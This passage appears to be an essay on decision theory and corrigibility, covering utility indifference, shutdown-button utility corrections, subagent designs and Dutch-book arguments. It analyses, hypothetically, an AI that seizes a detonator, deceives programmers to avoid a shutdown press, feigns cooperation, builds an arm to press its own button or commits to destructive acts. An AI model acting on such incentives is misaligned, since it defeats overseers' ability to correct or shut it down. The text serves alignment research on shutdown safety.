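Armstrong had arrived at this kind of agent several years earlier by a different route. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an artificial intelligence at the first sign that it has turned against people. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to remove its reason for doing so without having to understand everything else it valued.

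His method is *utility indifference*, which adjusts an agent's utility so that it gains nothing by changing the probability of a chosen event. Let X be a quantum measurement with two possible results, 0 and 1, wired up so that a 1 sets off the explosives. Sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to the measurement. Within each group, let A₀ be the average of the original utility u over the worlds where X = 0, weighted by probability, and let A₁ be the same average where X = 1. The new utility v equals u in worlds where X = 0. Where X = 1 it is

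v = u − A₁ + A₀.

The average of v is now A₀ for both results. Suppose an agent whose original utility is money has taken a bet that wins 1 if X = 0 and loses 100 if X = 1. With no other money at stake, A₀ = 1 and A₁ = −100, so in the losing worlds v = −100 + 100 + 1 = 1. The agent scores 1 for accepting, whichever result comes up, and 0 for refusing. In the losing worlds, the adjustment cancels the loss and adds winnings the agent never received, but only in the utility function, so the agent still loses the 100.

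Armstrong proves that the probability that X = 1 doesn't affect the agent's decisions before the measurement, so the agent decides as it would if that probability were vanishingly small. Even if the explosives are almost certain to go off, and the agent correctly predicts this, it will plan as if they were going to fail. A comment in *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* describes an imaginary paperclip-making AI that "acts as if it doesn't believe the explosives will work".

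Unlike the fund manager, who has no further interest in the fund after a crash, Armstrong's agent still cares what happens after the event. The construction raises or lowers the utility of all worlds with the same history and X = 1 by the same amount, so the agent still prefers the better ones among them. If the explosives left it running, it would go back to pursuing its original goal.

A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online discussion of the proposal, suggested giving the AI a false belief instead, by setting the prior probability of every world with X = 1 to zero and rescaling the rest. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same, but objected that the AI would have to believe something impossible. It might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and if the measurement did come out as 1, it would know that an impossible event had happened.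 The commenter also doubted that indifference to the explosives would achieve much, because the AI would still worry about other ways people might shut it down and would keep appearing cooperative until it could survive them all. Armstrong conceded that the explosives were not an ideal example.

He suggested another use, for an AI that answers questions. Its designers could pass each answer through a quantum process with a minute chance of erasing it before anyone reads it, and make the AI indifferent to whether the answer is erased. The AI would then choose its answers as if nobody would read them, even though it thinks someone almost certainly will. It would therefore have no reason to use its answers to influence people.

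In a later design, an operator sends a particular code of 100 binary digits down a wire that runs through a noisy gas. The code switches on a second machine. There is a tiny chance that the random motion of the gas replaces the code with 100 random digits, and the designer gives the agent constant utility in every world where this does not happen. The agent knows that the code will almost certainly arrive. But in the only worlds that matter to it, the chance that the random digits match the code is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so it acts as if the second machine will stay off. When the code arrives, the only worlds left that matter to it are those in which the gas produced the same code by accident, so it starts to act as if the machine is on. The agent could foresee that it would almost certainly make this change, but it gave almost no weight to the worlds in which the code arrives.

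The fund manager's bets usually turn out well, so the bettor may wait years for a crash. With the noisy wire, the bettor would hardly have to wait. For a billionth of a unit, the agent will sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if the code arrives, and the code will almost certainly arrive.

### A shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) contains the fullest treatment of the idea. The goal is a utility function that makes an agent shut down when its programmers press a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. In the model, the agent takes one action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The utility function has to combine U_N, which describes what the programmers want the agent to do in normal operation, as best they can specify it, with U_S, which rewards the agent for shutting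 down.

The simplest combination uses U_N if the programmers do not press the button and U_S if they do. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 to the agent, shutdown is worth 20, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If deceiving the programmers would cut the chance of a press to 0.1 but reduce the value of normal operation to 95, the agent would expect 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5 from doing so, and it would deceive them. If shutdown were worth 200, the agent would have a reason to provoke the programmers into pressing the button. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 100 removes both incentives until something changes the value of normal operation. If the agent won a lottery, for example, normal operation would be worth more than 100, and the agent would again want to prevent the press.

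Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction that depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E(U_N given no press; a) − E(U_S given a press; a).

If the programmers press the button, the agent's utility is U_S + f(a). The first term of the correction f(a) adds the utility the agent could have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Since f(a) doesn't depend on the agent's second action, an agent that has seen the press still chooses that action to maximise U_S, so it shuts down.

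Before the press, the agent's expected utility is easy to work out. If the programmers do not press the button, it is E(U_N given no press; a). If they do, it is E(U_S given a press; a) + f(a), in which the U_S terms cancel and leave E(U_N given no press; a) again. An average of two equal numbers does not depend on their weights, so the expected utility of a is simply

E(U; a) = E(U_N given no press; a).

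By Theorem 4, the agent always prefers whichever first action is better according to U_N, given no press. It will not accept even a slightly worse action by this measure just to change the probability of a press. It follows directly (Theorem 5) that the agent chooses its first action exactly as if it maximised U_N and believed that nobody would press the button.

Such an agent can take a bad gamble even when no bettor is involved. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. Suppose that including this feature would lower U_N by 1 unit, and that leaving it out would lower U_S by a million if the button were pressed. The agent leaves it out, because the million-unit fall in U_S raises the correction by a million, so the agent comes out 1 unit ahead even if the button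 is pressed and the machines keep running. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, but can still lead an agent to take bad gambles as if it had incorrect beliefs.

### One paperclip against a million

A bettor can make the gamble as lopsided as he likes. Suppose U_N is the number of paperclips the agent has, and the agent's credence that the programmers will press the button today is 0.01. The bettor offers to give the agent one paperclip if they don't press the button, provided the agent gives him a million if they do. He seals the terms in an envelope so that the programmers cannot learn of the bet. Accepting it therefore doesn't affect whether they press the button. For the agent, accepting has the following results compared with refusing.

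| | Credence | Change in paperclips | Change in adjusted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No press | 0.99 | +1 | +1 |
| Press | 0.01 | −1,000,000 | +1 on average |
| Expected change | | −9,999.01 | +1 |

The +1 in the "press" row comes from the correction, which adds 1 for the paperclip the agent would have won if there had been no press. It adds this whether or not U_S depends on paperclips. If U_S doesn't depend on them, losing a million leaves it unchanged. If U_S increases by 1 for each paperclip, the correction rises by a million to offset the loss.

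An agent that wanted only paperclips and acted on its credences would accept this bet only if its credence in a press were below 1 in 1,000,001. The indifferent agent accepts at any credence below 1, and would also accept if the stake were a billion. It makes no arithmetic mistake, and if asked, it would say that the probability of a press is 0.01.

There is a proof that no agent with consistent preferences can always be indifferent to an event in this sense and also bet sensibly on it. A cleverer correction therefore can't get rid of the bad bets while keeping both the indifference and consistent preferences.

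### When the agent can affect the event

Theorem 13 applies only to events the agent cannot affect. If the agent can affect Z, P(Z) × c depends on which act it chooses. An agent that gets a high enough constant when Z happens will try to bring Z about, and one that gets a low constant will try to prevent it. If the manager's fixed sum were larger than the share he expected in a normal year, he would welcome a crash, though he could not cause one.

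The 2015 correction removes the incentive to pay merely to change the probability of a press. But the proof of Theorem 4 does not rule out the agent influencing the button, so a strange kind of manipulation is still possible. Soares and colleagues give an example with a fair coin. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails 0. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

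If the agent only watches, and the programmers' decision to press doesn't depend on the coin, heads still has probability 1/2 given no press. The agent's score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Heads is then certain given no press, and the score is 10. So the agent builds the arm.

The arm doesn't affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. After tails, the arm presses the button, and the correction credits the agent with the 10 it would expect if the button were not pressed. The expected result with the arm is still 5 by the original U_N. A bettor could sell the agent the arm for 4 units, since 10 − 4 is more than 5, but the agent would gain nothing for those 4 units according to U_N.

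He could also combine the arm with a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket pays 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it is worth 0.1 on average. If the arm presses the button whenever the ticket loses, the ticket is certain to win given no press, and the agent would pay 50 for it. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could take wild gambles and have its own button pressed in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive action after bad news so that the programmers would press the button. If a mechanism already pressed the button after heads, the agent would want to dismantle that mechanism.

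They compare this with evidential decision theory, which David Lewis criticised for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The arm is valuable to the agent only because it changes what an unpressed button would be evidence for. (Some proposed agents cut the causal link between the coin and the button when they evaluate the arm, instead of conditioning on there being no press.)

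A similar objection came up in the 2010 discussion. A commenter imagined being indifferent to death and playing a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of losing 1 and a 1 per cent chance of winning 99, which has an expected value of zero. If the commenter committed to dying after a loss, they would survive only if they won, so the policy would seem to be worth 99. Armstrong replied that his method compares only worlds with the same history up to the measurement. The ticket has already lost by the time the detonator is triggered, so dying is assigned the same utility as surviving with a losing ticket, which is −1. The commenter accepted this.

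The reply works because the lottery comes first. In the coin example, the agent learns about the coin and the button in a single observation, and one correction covers both results of the toss. A separate correction for a coin that has already landed tails would compare a press with no press after tails, and give the agent 0 instead of 10. That would remove the benefit of the arm if the arm might fail. If the arm never fails, the comparison is impossible because there are no worlds with tails and an unpressed button. This is one of Armstrong's reasons for preferring a quantum measurement, whose result the agent cannot work out in advance. Even then, the agent would accept a bad bet on the measurement itself.

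Acting on a fixed, nonzero probability of a press leads to similar trouble. Arbital's *Utility indifference* discusses an agent that gives a weight of 0.75 to what happens without a press and 0.25 to what happens with one, regardless of its credences. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of striking the Earth. The agent commits itself to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, and then acts as if this had cut the chance of a strike to 25 per cent. Similarly, by committing itself to pressing if and only if a lottery ticket loses, it can treat any ticket as having a 75 per cent chance of winning. If money counted equally with and without a press, it would pay up to 75p for a ticket with a £1 prize, however unlikely the ticket was to win.

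### Which utility function makes the bet bad

Whether a bet is good depends on the agent's utility function as well as its beliefs. The sealed paperclip bet is terrible by the indifferent agent's credence and U_N, which counts every paperclip the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent seems to bet against its own beliefs. But the bet is good by the same credence and the adjusted utility function. It is also good by U_N and a probability of zero for a press, so an observer who took U_N to be the agent's goal would conclude that the agent had a false belief.

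The agent maximises the adjusted function, so by its own standards it has not made a bad choice. The complaint that the bet is bad combines the agent's credence with someone else's utility function. The fund manager's contract has the same effect as the correction, and in a crash the investors bear the loss. In the paperclip case, whoever owns the paperclips, presumably the programmers or their employer, loses what the bettor gains.

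These bets can harm the programmers even if they don't fully trust U_N. If they press the button because they have realised that they don't want so many paperclips, losing a million of them would hardly matter. But the bettor can ask for anything that U_N counts and that the agent controls, including money, which the programmers will still want after a shutdown. The programmers can't protect the money by making U_S penalise such losses, because the correction cancels the penalty when the agent decides whether to bet.

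The penalty does take effect after a press, because the agent then chooses its second action by U_S alone. If U_S counts the million paperclips and the agent can still avoid handing them over, it will try to keep them. A careful bettor would therefore insist on holding the stake in advance, and the agent would not object, because it acts as if it were certain to get the stake back.

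## Agents that ignore how their choices are connected to events

The fund manager and the indifferent agents act on distorted probabilities because of what they want. An agent with ordinary wants can also act on distorted probabilities if it uses every correlation it knows about to predict events but ignores some of them when it chooses. Many philosophers think an agent should choose this way, a view called causal decision theory.

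### Two ways to evaluate an act

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a standard example in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Suppose smoking itself is harmless and half of all people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80 per cent smoke and 30 per cent get cancer. Of those who don't, 20 per cent smoke and 5 per cent get cancer. Then 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion, so 25 per cent of smokers get cancer (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05), compared with 10 per cent of non-smokers.

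An agent who doesn't know whether it has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. It values the pleasure at 1 and getting cancer at −100. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act a by E(U given a), the agent's expected utility given that it performs a. Smoking scores 1 − 25 = −24 and abstaining scores −10, so the agent abstains.

*Causal decision theory* uses E(U given do(a)) instead. The *do-operator*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents an intervention from outside. A causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its causes. To find the effects of do(smoke), we delete the equation for smoking and substitute "smokes" for that variable in the other equations. The deleted equation was the only link from the lesion to smoking, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.5 and the probability of cancer is 0.175 whatever the agent does.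 Smoking scores 1 − 17.5 = −16.5 and abstaining scores −17.5, so the agent smokes. Sjölander calls this example relatively uncontroversial, and most people think it would be a mistake to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news.

But the agent now uses a probability of 0.175 for cancer when it chooses, and 0.25 once it has smoked. If a bettor lets it sell a cancer ticket for 0.20 as part of the decision to smoke, it expects to gain 0.025 when it makes that decision, but after smoking it expects to lose 0.05 on the same ticket.

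The two theories agree if the agent knows itself well enough. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, and the agent has already noticed whether it has the urge. Smoking then gives it no further evidence about the lesion. The theories can disagree only if something outside the agent carries information about its choice that the agent lacks, as a good predictor of its behaviour would.

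### Two boxes at a dollar each

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case with a predictor. An agent can take an opaque box, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take only the opaque box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. Under causal decision theory, it should take both, because its choice can't change what is already in the boxes. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends the causal answer and argues that a predictor could reach a useful accuracy just by sorting people into categories and recording what each category tends to choose.

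Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may end up much poorer than someone who takes one, but he still gains at least $1,000, so a bettor can't profit from his choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) therefore looks for an offer that a causal reasoner would accept at a loss.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and she could predict the results of any random device he has.

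Before he makes up his mind, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she expected him to take box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to take neither. A box is empty only if she expected him to take it, so

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂ and P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. The box with that probability is worth at least 1/2 × $3 = $1.50 to him. He expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it, so under causal decision theory he buys.

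Whichever box he buys, though, the seller predicted that choice with probability 0.75. The box therefore contains $3 with probability 0.25 and is worth $0.75 on average, so the buyer loses an average of $0.25 to the seller. As soon as he has paid, he will agree with her that the box is worth only $0.75 on average. An evidential reasoner uses the probability of 0.25 from the start and buys nothing.

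Suppose the buyer starts with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.1. He thinks box 2 contains money with probability 0.7 and expects to gain $1.10 from it. In effect, he buys three tickets, at a third of a dollar each, on the event that she didn't expect him to take box 2. His acting probability for that event is 0.7, and his credence after the purchase is 0.25.

With $3 in the boxes, the seller profits at any accuracy above 2/3, not just at 3/4, and with a smaller prize she can profit at any accuracy better than chance. If she is right with probability 0.55 and sets the prize at $2.10, the buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05, but on average he loses 1 − 0.45 × 2.10 dollars, or about five and a half cents.

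### Disputing the prediction

A defender of causal decision theory can deny that the seller could predict such a buyer. Whichever box the buyer leans towards, he becomes more confident that the money is in the other one, so his preference can keep switching. Neal finds a similar loop in the philosopher Arif Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem, where a participant takes one box or two and then has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Neal concludes that a realistic predictor could predict choices in Newcomb's problem but not in Ahmed's. If the same were true of the two boxes for sale, the seller would have to guess.

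I should not overrate this loop, however, because real people don't follow it for long before they pick a box.

 

People also tend to be predictable even when this costs them money. Most rock-paper-scissors players fall into patterns, and Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A deterministic computer program is even easier to predict, because a seller who has its source code can run it and see what it buys. Anyone who defends causal decision theory by arguing that its followers are unpredictable would therefore have to say that no deterministic program can follow it.

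Neal argues that if a predictor simulated a person's thoughts accurately enough, the person couldn't tell whether he was the original or the simulation. His choice might then cause the prediction, so even a causal reasoner should take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the seller predicts by such a simulation, the calculation that made the buyer expect $0.50 would fail too, because it assumes that the buyer can't affect the prediction. The argument doesn't apply if the seller has only studied the buyer's habits.

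Others may accept that the offer is possible but say that causal decision theory was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's merits.

### Randomising

If the buyer could toss a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would find money half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But causal decision theory doesn't require him to toss it. For any fixed beliefs about the boxes, tossing a coin is never better than taking the box he thinks more likely to be full, and it is equally good only when he thinks both are equally likely to be full. The buyer who gives box 2 a probability of 0.7 would therefore not toss the coin.

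The seller can also punish the buyer for randomising. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest solution, she watches him and removes the money if he tosses a coin. Tossing the coin then causes him to lose his dollar, so he picks a box without tossing one, and the original argument applies. If she instead left both boxes empty because she expected him to toss a coin, he might suspect that they were empty and refuse to buy.

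How well punishing an agent for randomising works depends on how the predictor detects it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a predictor that in effect runs four simulations of the agent and fills a box only if all four do the same thing. An agent that always buys, and tosses a fair coin to choose the box, loses about 81 cents on average. If it instead buys only one time in twenty, all four simulations decline with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, in which case the predictor puts $3 in a box at random. The rare purchases are then worth about $1.22 each, so the agent gains about a cent per offer. An ordinary causal reasoner has no particular reason to adopt this policy, because with fixed beliefs about the boxes, it would never expect buying sometimes to be better than both always buying and never buying.

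### Refusing to buy

A cautious buyer might keep his dollar. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells present similar problems that also include a safe option. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) shows that causal decision theory recommends the risky option in these problems only if the agent is risk-neutral.

The buyer would have to be very cautious to refuse this bet. The stakes are too small for the diminishing value of money to matter, so he would have to give less weight to the chance of winning. The decision weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated turn a probability of 0.5 into about 0.42, which still values the $3 prize at about $1.26, more than the $1 price. He refuses only if the weight is below 1/3. The seller can also raise the prize to $3.90 and still make 2.5 cents per sale, and the buyer would then refuse only if the weight were below about 0.26.

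Oesterheld and Conitzer are more sympathetic to a buyer with imprecise credences. He might use two sets of probabilities, one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worse. He would then buy neither box, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is better under every set. This keeps much of causal decision theory, but the buyer no longer has a single probability for each event.

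In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) warns against judging theories by their returns, because for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. He describes a case with several choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can earn the most in every situation. Their narrower complaint is that the causal buyer makes a purchase that loses him money when he could have kept all of it by not buying.

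### Which credences the buyer should use

The argument for buying uses the credences the buyer had before he decided. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz thinks this is the wrong version of causal decision theory. In Schwarz's version, an act must maximise expected utility according to the agent's credences when choosing it.

None of the buyer's options passes this test. If he is about to buy one box, he thinks the money is probably in the other. If he is about to buy nothing, he thinks both boxes probably contain money. Schwarz concludes that he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he can expect a profit and does better than the evidential reasoner. If she can foresee it, he has no stable option. The idea that buying is right doesn't appeal to Schwarz, but he could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle what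 to do here.

This defends the theory well against the charge that it recommends the purchase, but it helps the buyer less, because he still has to do something. If he buys a box and the seller can predict which one, she makes the same profit as before.

### From an expected loss to a sure one

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the offer into a Dutch strategy. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will cancel the offer. He can't commit in advance, and on Monday he predicts his own purchase as he would predict anyone else's. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He is therefore certain to lose money, although he could have avoided any loss by refusing both offers. Schwarz replies that paying makes sense only for someone who expects to make a foolish purchase on Tuesday, which his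 version of the theory doesn't permit.

The choice of credences matters again in Ahmed's "Psycho Insurance". Pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor expected it and earns $1 if not. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that presses and bets loses $0.50 whatever the prediction was. Ahmed argues that a causal reasoner will press and bet if it starts out thinking that the predictor probably expected it to press. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that this belief should change as the agent deliberates. Not pressing and then betting is also a stable choice, and it is worth $0.50 to an agent that expects the prediction to be right. An agent that picks the best stable choice avoids the loss.

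Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* exploits the moment when an agent stops deciding and goes back to predicting. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted where the agent will be and is waiting there. The agent can stay or run. While deciding, a causal reasoner that is evenly split between the two gives itself a 50 per cent chance of escape. Once it has acted, it is sure it will die.

As part of the decision, the bettor offers a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts. Right after it decides, the bettor offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now sees no chance of surviving, so it accepts again. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent has lost 0.5 whether it lives or dies. It loses even if it foresees the second offer, because the bettor will make that offer whether or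 not it takes the first bet. While deciding, the agent values taking only the second deal at 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it prefers to take both and lose 0.5.

The method also works in other cases where causal and evidential expectations differ. Suppose the agent with the possible lesion hasn't yet worked out whether it will smoke, and gives smoking a probability of 0.5. The bettor sells it a contract that has no effect unless it smokes. If it smokes, the agent pays the bettor a further 0.21, and the bettor pays the agent 1 if it gets cancer. Before deciding, the agent values the contract at 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.21) = 0.02 and buys it for 0.01. While deciding, it values the contract at 0.175 − 0.21 = −0.035 if it smokes and at 0 if it doesn't, so either way it is willing to sell the contract back for 0.005. The agent has then lost 0.005, and the bettor didn't need to know whether it would smoke.

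Demski concludes that causal expectations should equal evidential ones for any act the agent might take. One could accept this and keep causal decision theory by holding that a causal model should include the connection between an agent's choice and a good prediction of it.

The argument has limits. The less probable the act, the less the bettor can win. If the agent already knows that it will smoke, it has raised its credence in the lesion to 0.8, so both calculations give cancer a probability of 0.25. The bets can also change the choice. A commenter imagined an agent that would take the worse of two paths only if a cosmic ray had disturbed its workings, and pointed out that a large enough side bet could make that path the better one, so that taking it would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray. Demski answered by rearranging the bets and making them very small.

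### Two subagents and a button

In causal decision theory, the do-operator cuts the links into the agent's own act. A designer can also use it to cut the links into some other event. One proposal for an AI with a shutdown button does this with two *subagents*, separate decision-makers inside the same AI.

The working subagent maximises U_N, the utility function for normal operation, supposing do(button not pressed). The shutdown subagent maximises U_S, which rewards shutting down, supposing do(button pressed). The AI acts only when both agree, and otherwise takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

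This removes the reason to build the mechanical arm that pressed the button after tails. The earlier agent conditioned on the button not being pressed, which made heads certain if the arm was in place. The working subagent instead ignores the link from the arm to the button, so it still thinks the coin is fair and expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 with or without the arm.

Each subagent would bet all its influence on whether someone will press the button. The working subagent acts as if there will be no press, so by its own reckoning it loses nothing by promising to obey the shutdown subagent after one. Likewise, the shutdown subagent would promise to obey the working subagent if nobody presses the button. Under this deal, the button's state determines which subagent controls the AI, as the designers intended. One commenter warned that if the button can be pressed at several times, the subagents might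 agree that its state in the first round settles control permanently, so that a press in the second round would have no effect. To handle repeated rounds, the proposal adds a subagent for each time at which the first press could come.

Requiring the subagents to agree also blocks some bad bets. The working subagent would accept the sealed bet that wins one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does. The shutdown subagent would veto this bet if U_S counts paperclips, but otherwise it would have no reason to object.

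The veto does not stop bets on how the button is connected to other things. A commenter objected that the agent would bet strongly on the button being independent of the human who presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew that it wasn't. Suppose the human will press the button with probability 0.01 and the button always works. A bettor offers a ticket that pays 1 if the human's action and the state of the button disagree. Under the AI's predictive model, the ticket is worthless. The working subagent holds the button fixed as unpressed and still thinks the human may press it, so it values the ticket at 0.01. The shutdown subagent holds the button fixed as pressed and thinks the human probably won't press it, so it values the ticket at 0.99.

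If both care about money, they will agree to pay 0.009 for it. The bettor can do better by charging 0.009 if the button stays unpressed and 0.98 if it is pressed. Each subagent considers only the price for the state it supposes and finds that price a bargain. The AI loses whatever happens, and the bettor makes 0.99 × 0.009 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 0.019, on average.

One of the proposal's authors replied that this was not necessarily fatal, since an AI that accepts shutdown will probably have to be inefficient in some ways, and suggested adding a third subagent that bets on the true model. Without that addition, the AI's bets on the button don't reveal how likely it thinks a press is. The working subagent would pay nothing for a ticket that pays 1 if the button is pressed, and the shutdown subagent would pay almost 1, so any price the AI quotes depends mainly on how much bargaining power its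 designers gave to each.

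## When a bettor can guarantee a profit

The AI with two subagents lost money whether or not anyone pressed the button. No bettor can guarantee a loss for the fund manager with bets placed at a single time, even though the manager's bets cost the fund far more on average. A theorem about betting prices and its converse explain the difference.

### Prices that break the axioms

Suppose an agent's fair price is 0.15 for a ticket that pays 1 if the market crashes, and 0.95 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. The bettor sells the agent both tickets for a total of 1.10. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the agent loses 0.10 whether or not the market crashes.

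The *Dutch book theorem* generalises this. If an agent's fair prices break any of the axioms of probability, there is a finite set of bets at those prices on which the agent loses whatever happens. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008) proves this for each of the three axioms in turn.

An agent breaks the first axiom if it has a negative price for a ticket. Suppose its price for a crash ticket is −0.05. If it sells at that price, it pays the bettor 0.05 to take the ticket, and it owes him another 1 if there is a crash. The agent loses at least 0.05 whether or not there is a crash.

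An agent breaks the second rule if its price for a ticket that is certain to pay 1 is not 1. It will sell the ticket at 0.97 or buy it at 1.03, depending on its price, and lose 0.03 either way.

The third axiom requires the price of a bet that either of two mutually exclusive events will happen to equal the sum of their separate prices. Suppose an agent prices a ticket on a recession at 0.25, a recession with a crash at 0.08, and a recession without one at 0.12. The bettor sells the agent the general recession ticket for 0.25 and buys the other two from it for a total of 0.20. If there is a recession, the agent collects 1 on the ticket it holds and pays 1 on one of the tickets it sold. If there isn't, nobody owes anything. The agent loses 0.05 in either case. If it had priced the general ticket at 0.15, the bettor could have made the same profit by reversing all three trades.

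The proof assumes that an agent willing to make each bet on its own will make them all together. Hájek calls this the package principle, and it can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 wagers but refuse to make both, because he could end up walking home. Smaller stakes would solve his problem, but they would not help in one of Hájek's own examples. In it, a man is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but he knows that she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes a bet on her good mood worth less to him.

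### Why coherent prices are safe

As Hájek points out, the theorem would be a poor reason to obey the axioms if agents that obeyed them could be made to lose in the same way. The *converse Dutch book theorem* shows that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* and independent work by Sherman Lehman both proved this in 1955.

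The proof is short. Let q(A) be the agent's price for a ticket on A, and use the same numbers q as probabilities. Buying the ticket gains 1 − q(A) if A happens and loses q(A) if it doesn't, so the average result is

q(A) × (1 − q(A)) − (1 − q(A)) × q(A) = 0.

Selling the ticket reverses the sign of each net payoff, so the average is again zero. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so any finite set of such bets also has an average of zero. No such set can lose in every possible state, because its average would then be below zero.

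For example, suppose the agent's prices are 0.10 for a crash ticket and 0.90 for a no-crash ticket. The bettor sells the agent x crash tickets and y no-crash tickets, where a negative number means he buys them. The agent's result is 0.9 × (x − y) in a crash and 0.1 × (y − x) otherwise. Whenever one of these is a loss, the other is a gain.

The proof holds whether q is the agent's credence, someone else's credence or a set of numbers that nobody believes, so any coherent prices protect the agent from a sure loss.

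The restriction to a finite number of bets matters, though. Suppose someone will name a positive whole number, and an agent thinks every number is equally likely. Its price for a ticket on each number must be 0, because if it were any higher, the prices of enough tickets would add up to more than 1. These prices satisfy the three axioms. But if the agent gives away a ticket on every number, one ticket must win, and the agent loses 1 for certain. A fourth axiom, *countable additivity*, rules out such prices by extending the third axiom to infinite lists of events. De Finetti and Savage both declined to impose it on rational beliefs. The danger is theoretical, since nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets.

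### One distorted distribution

The manager's acting probabilities are his credences conditional on there being no crash:

q(A) = P(A and no crash) / P(no crash).

These prices obey the probability axioms. They are never negative, and a certain event has a price of P(no crash)/P(no crash), which is 1. If two events exclude each other, the numerator for "either one happens" is the sum of their numerators, so its price is the sum of their prices. The earlier figures for recessions and crashes give the following prices.

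| Ticket | Worth by his credence | His price |
|---|---|---|
| Recession and crash | 0.08 | 0 |
| Recession, no crash | 0.12 | 0.133 |
| Crash, no recession | 0.02 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.78 | 0.867 |

Both columns add up to 1, so by the converse theorem, no bettor can use simultaneous bets with the manager to guarantee that the fund loses. Since q gives all its weight to states without a crash, any set of bets that the manager accepts must leave the fund no worse off in at least one of those states. For example, a bettor who buys recession tickets from him at 0.14 loses that money if there is no recession.

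A bettor also can't guarantee a profit against the farmer, who prices a dry summer at 2/3, or against the indifferent agent, which acts as if nobody will press its button. If an agent prices every bet by one coherent distribution, a bettor can make it lose in expectation as often as he likes, but he can't make a loss certain, even if the distribution is badly distorted.

The manager does fail Shimony's stricter test of 1955, strict coherence, which rules out accepting a bet that can lose and cannot win. Giving away crash tickets is such a bet, and he has no reason to refuse it. Kemeny showed that to pass this test an agent needs one more axiom, which he called highly controversial. In substance, the axiom allows a probability of 0 only for what is impossible.

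This is the right condition when the number of states is finite. An agent whose price for a possible event is 0 fails just as the manager does. If every possible state has a positive probability, a set of bets that sometimes loses and never wins must lose on average, which no set of bets at coherent prices does. The axiom is harder to accept when there are infinitely many possibilities. A dart can land on any point of a board, but no distribution gives every point a positive probability.

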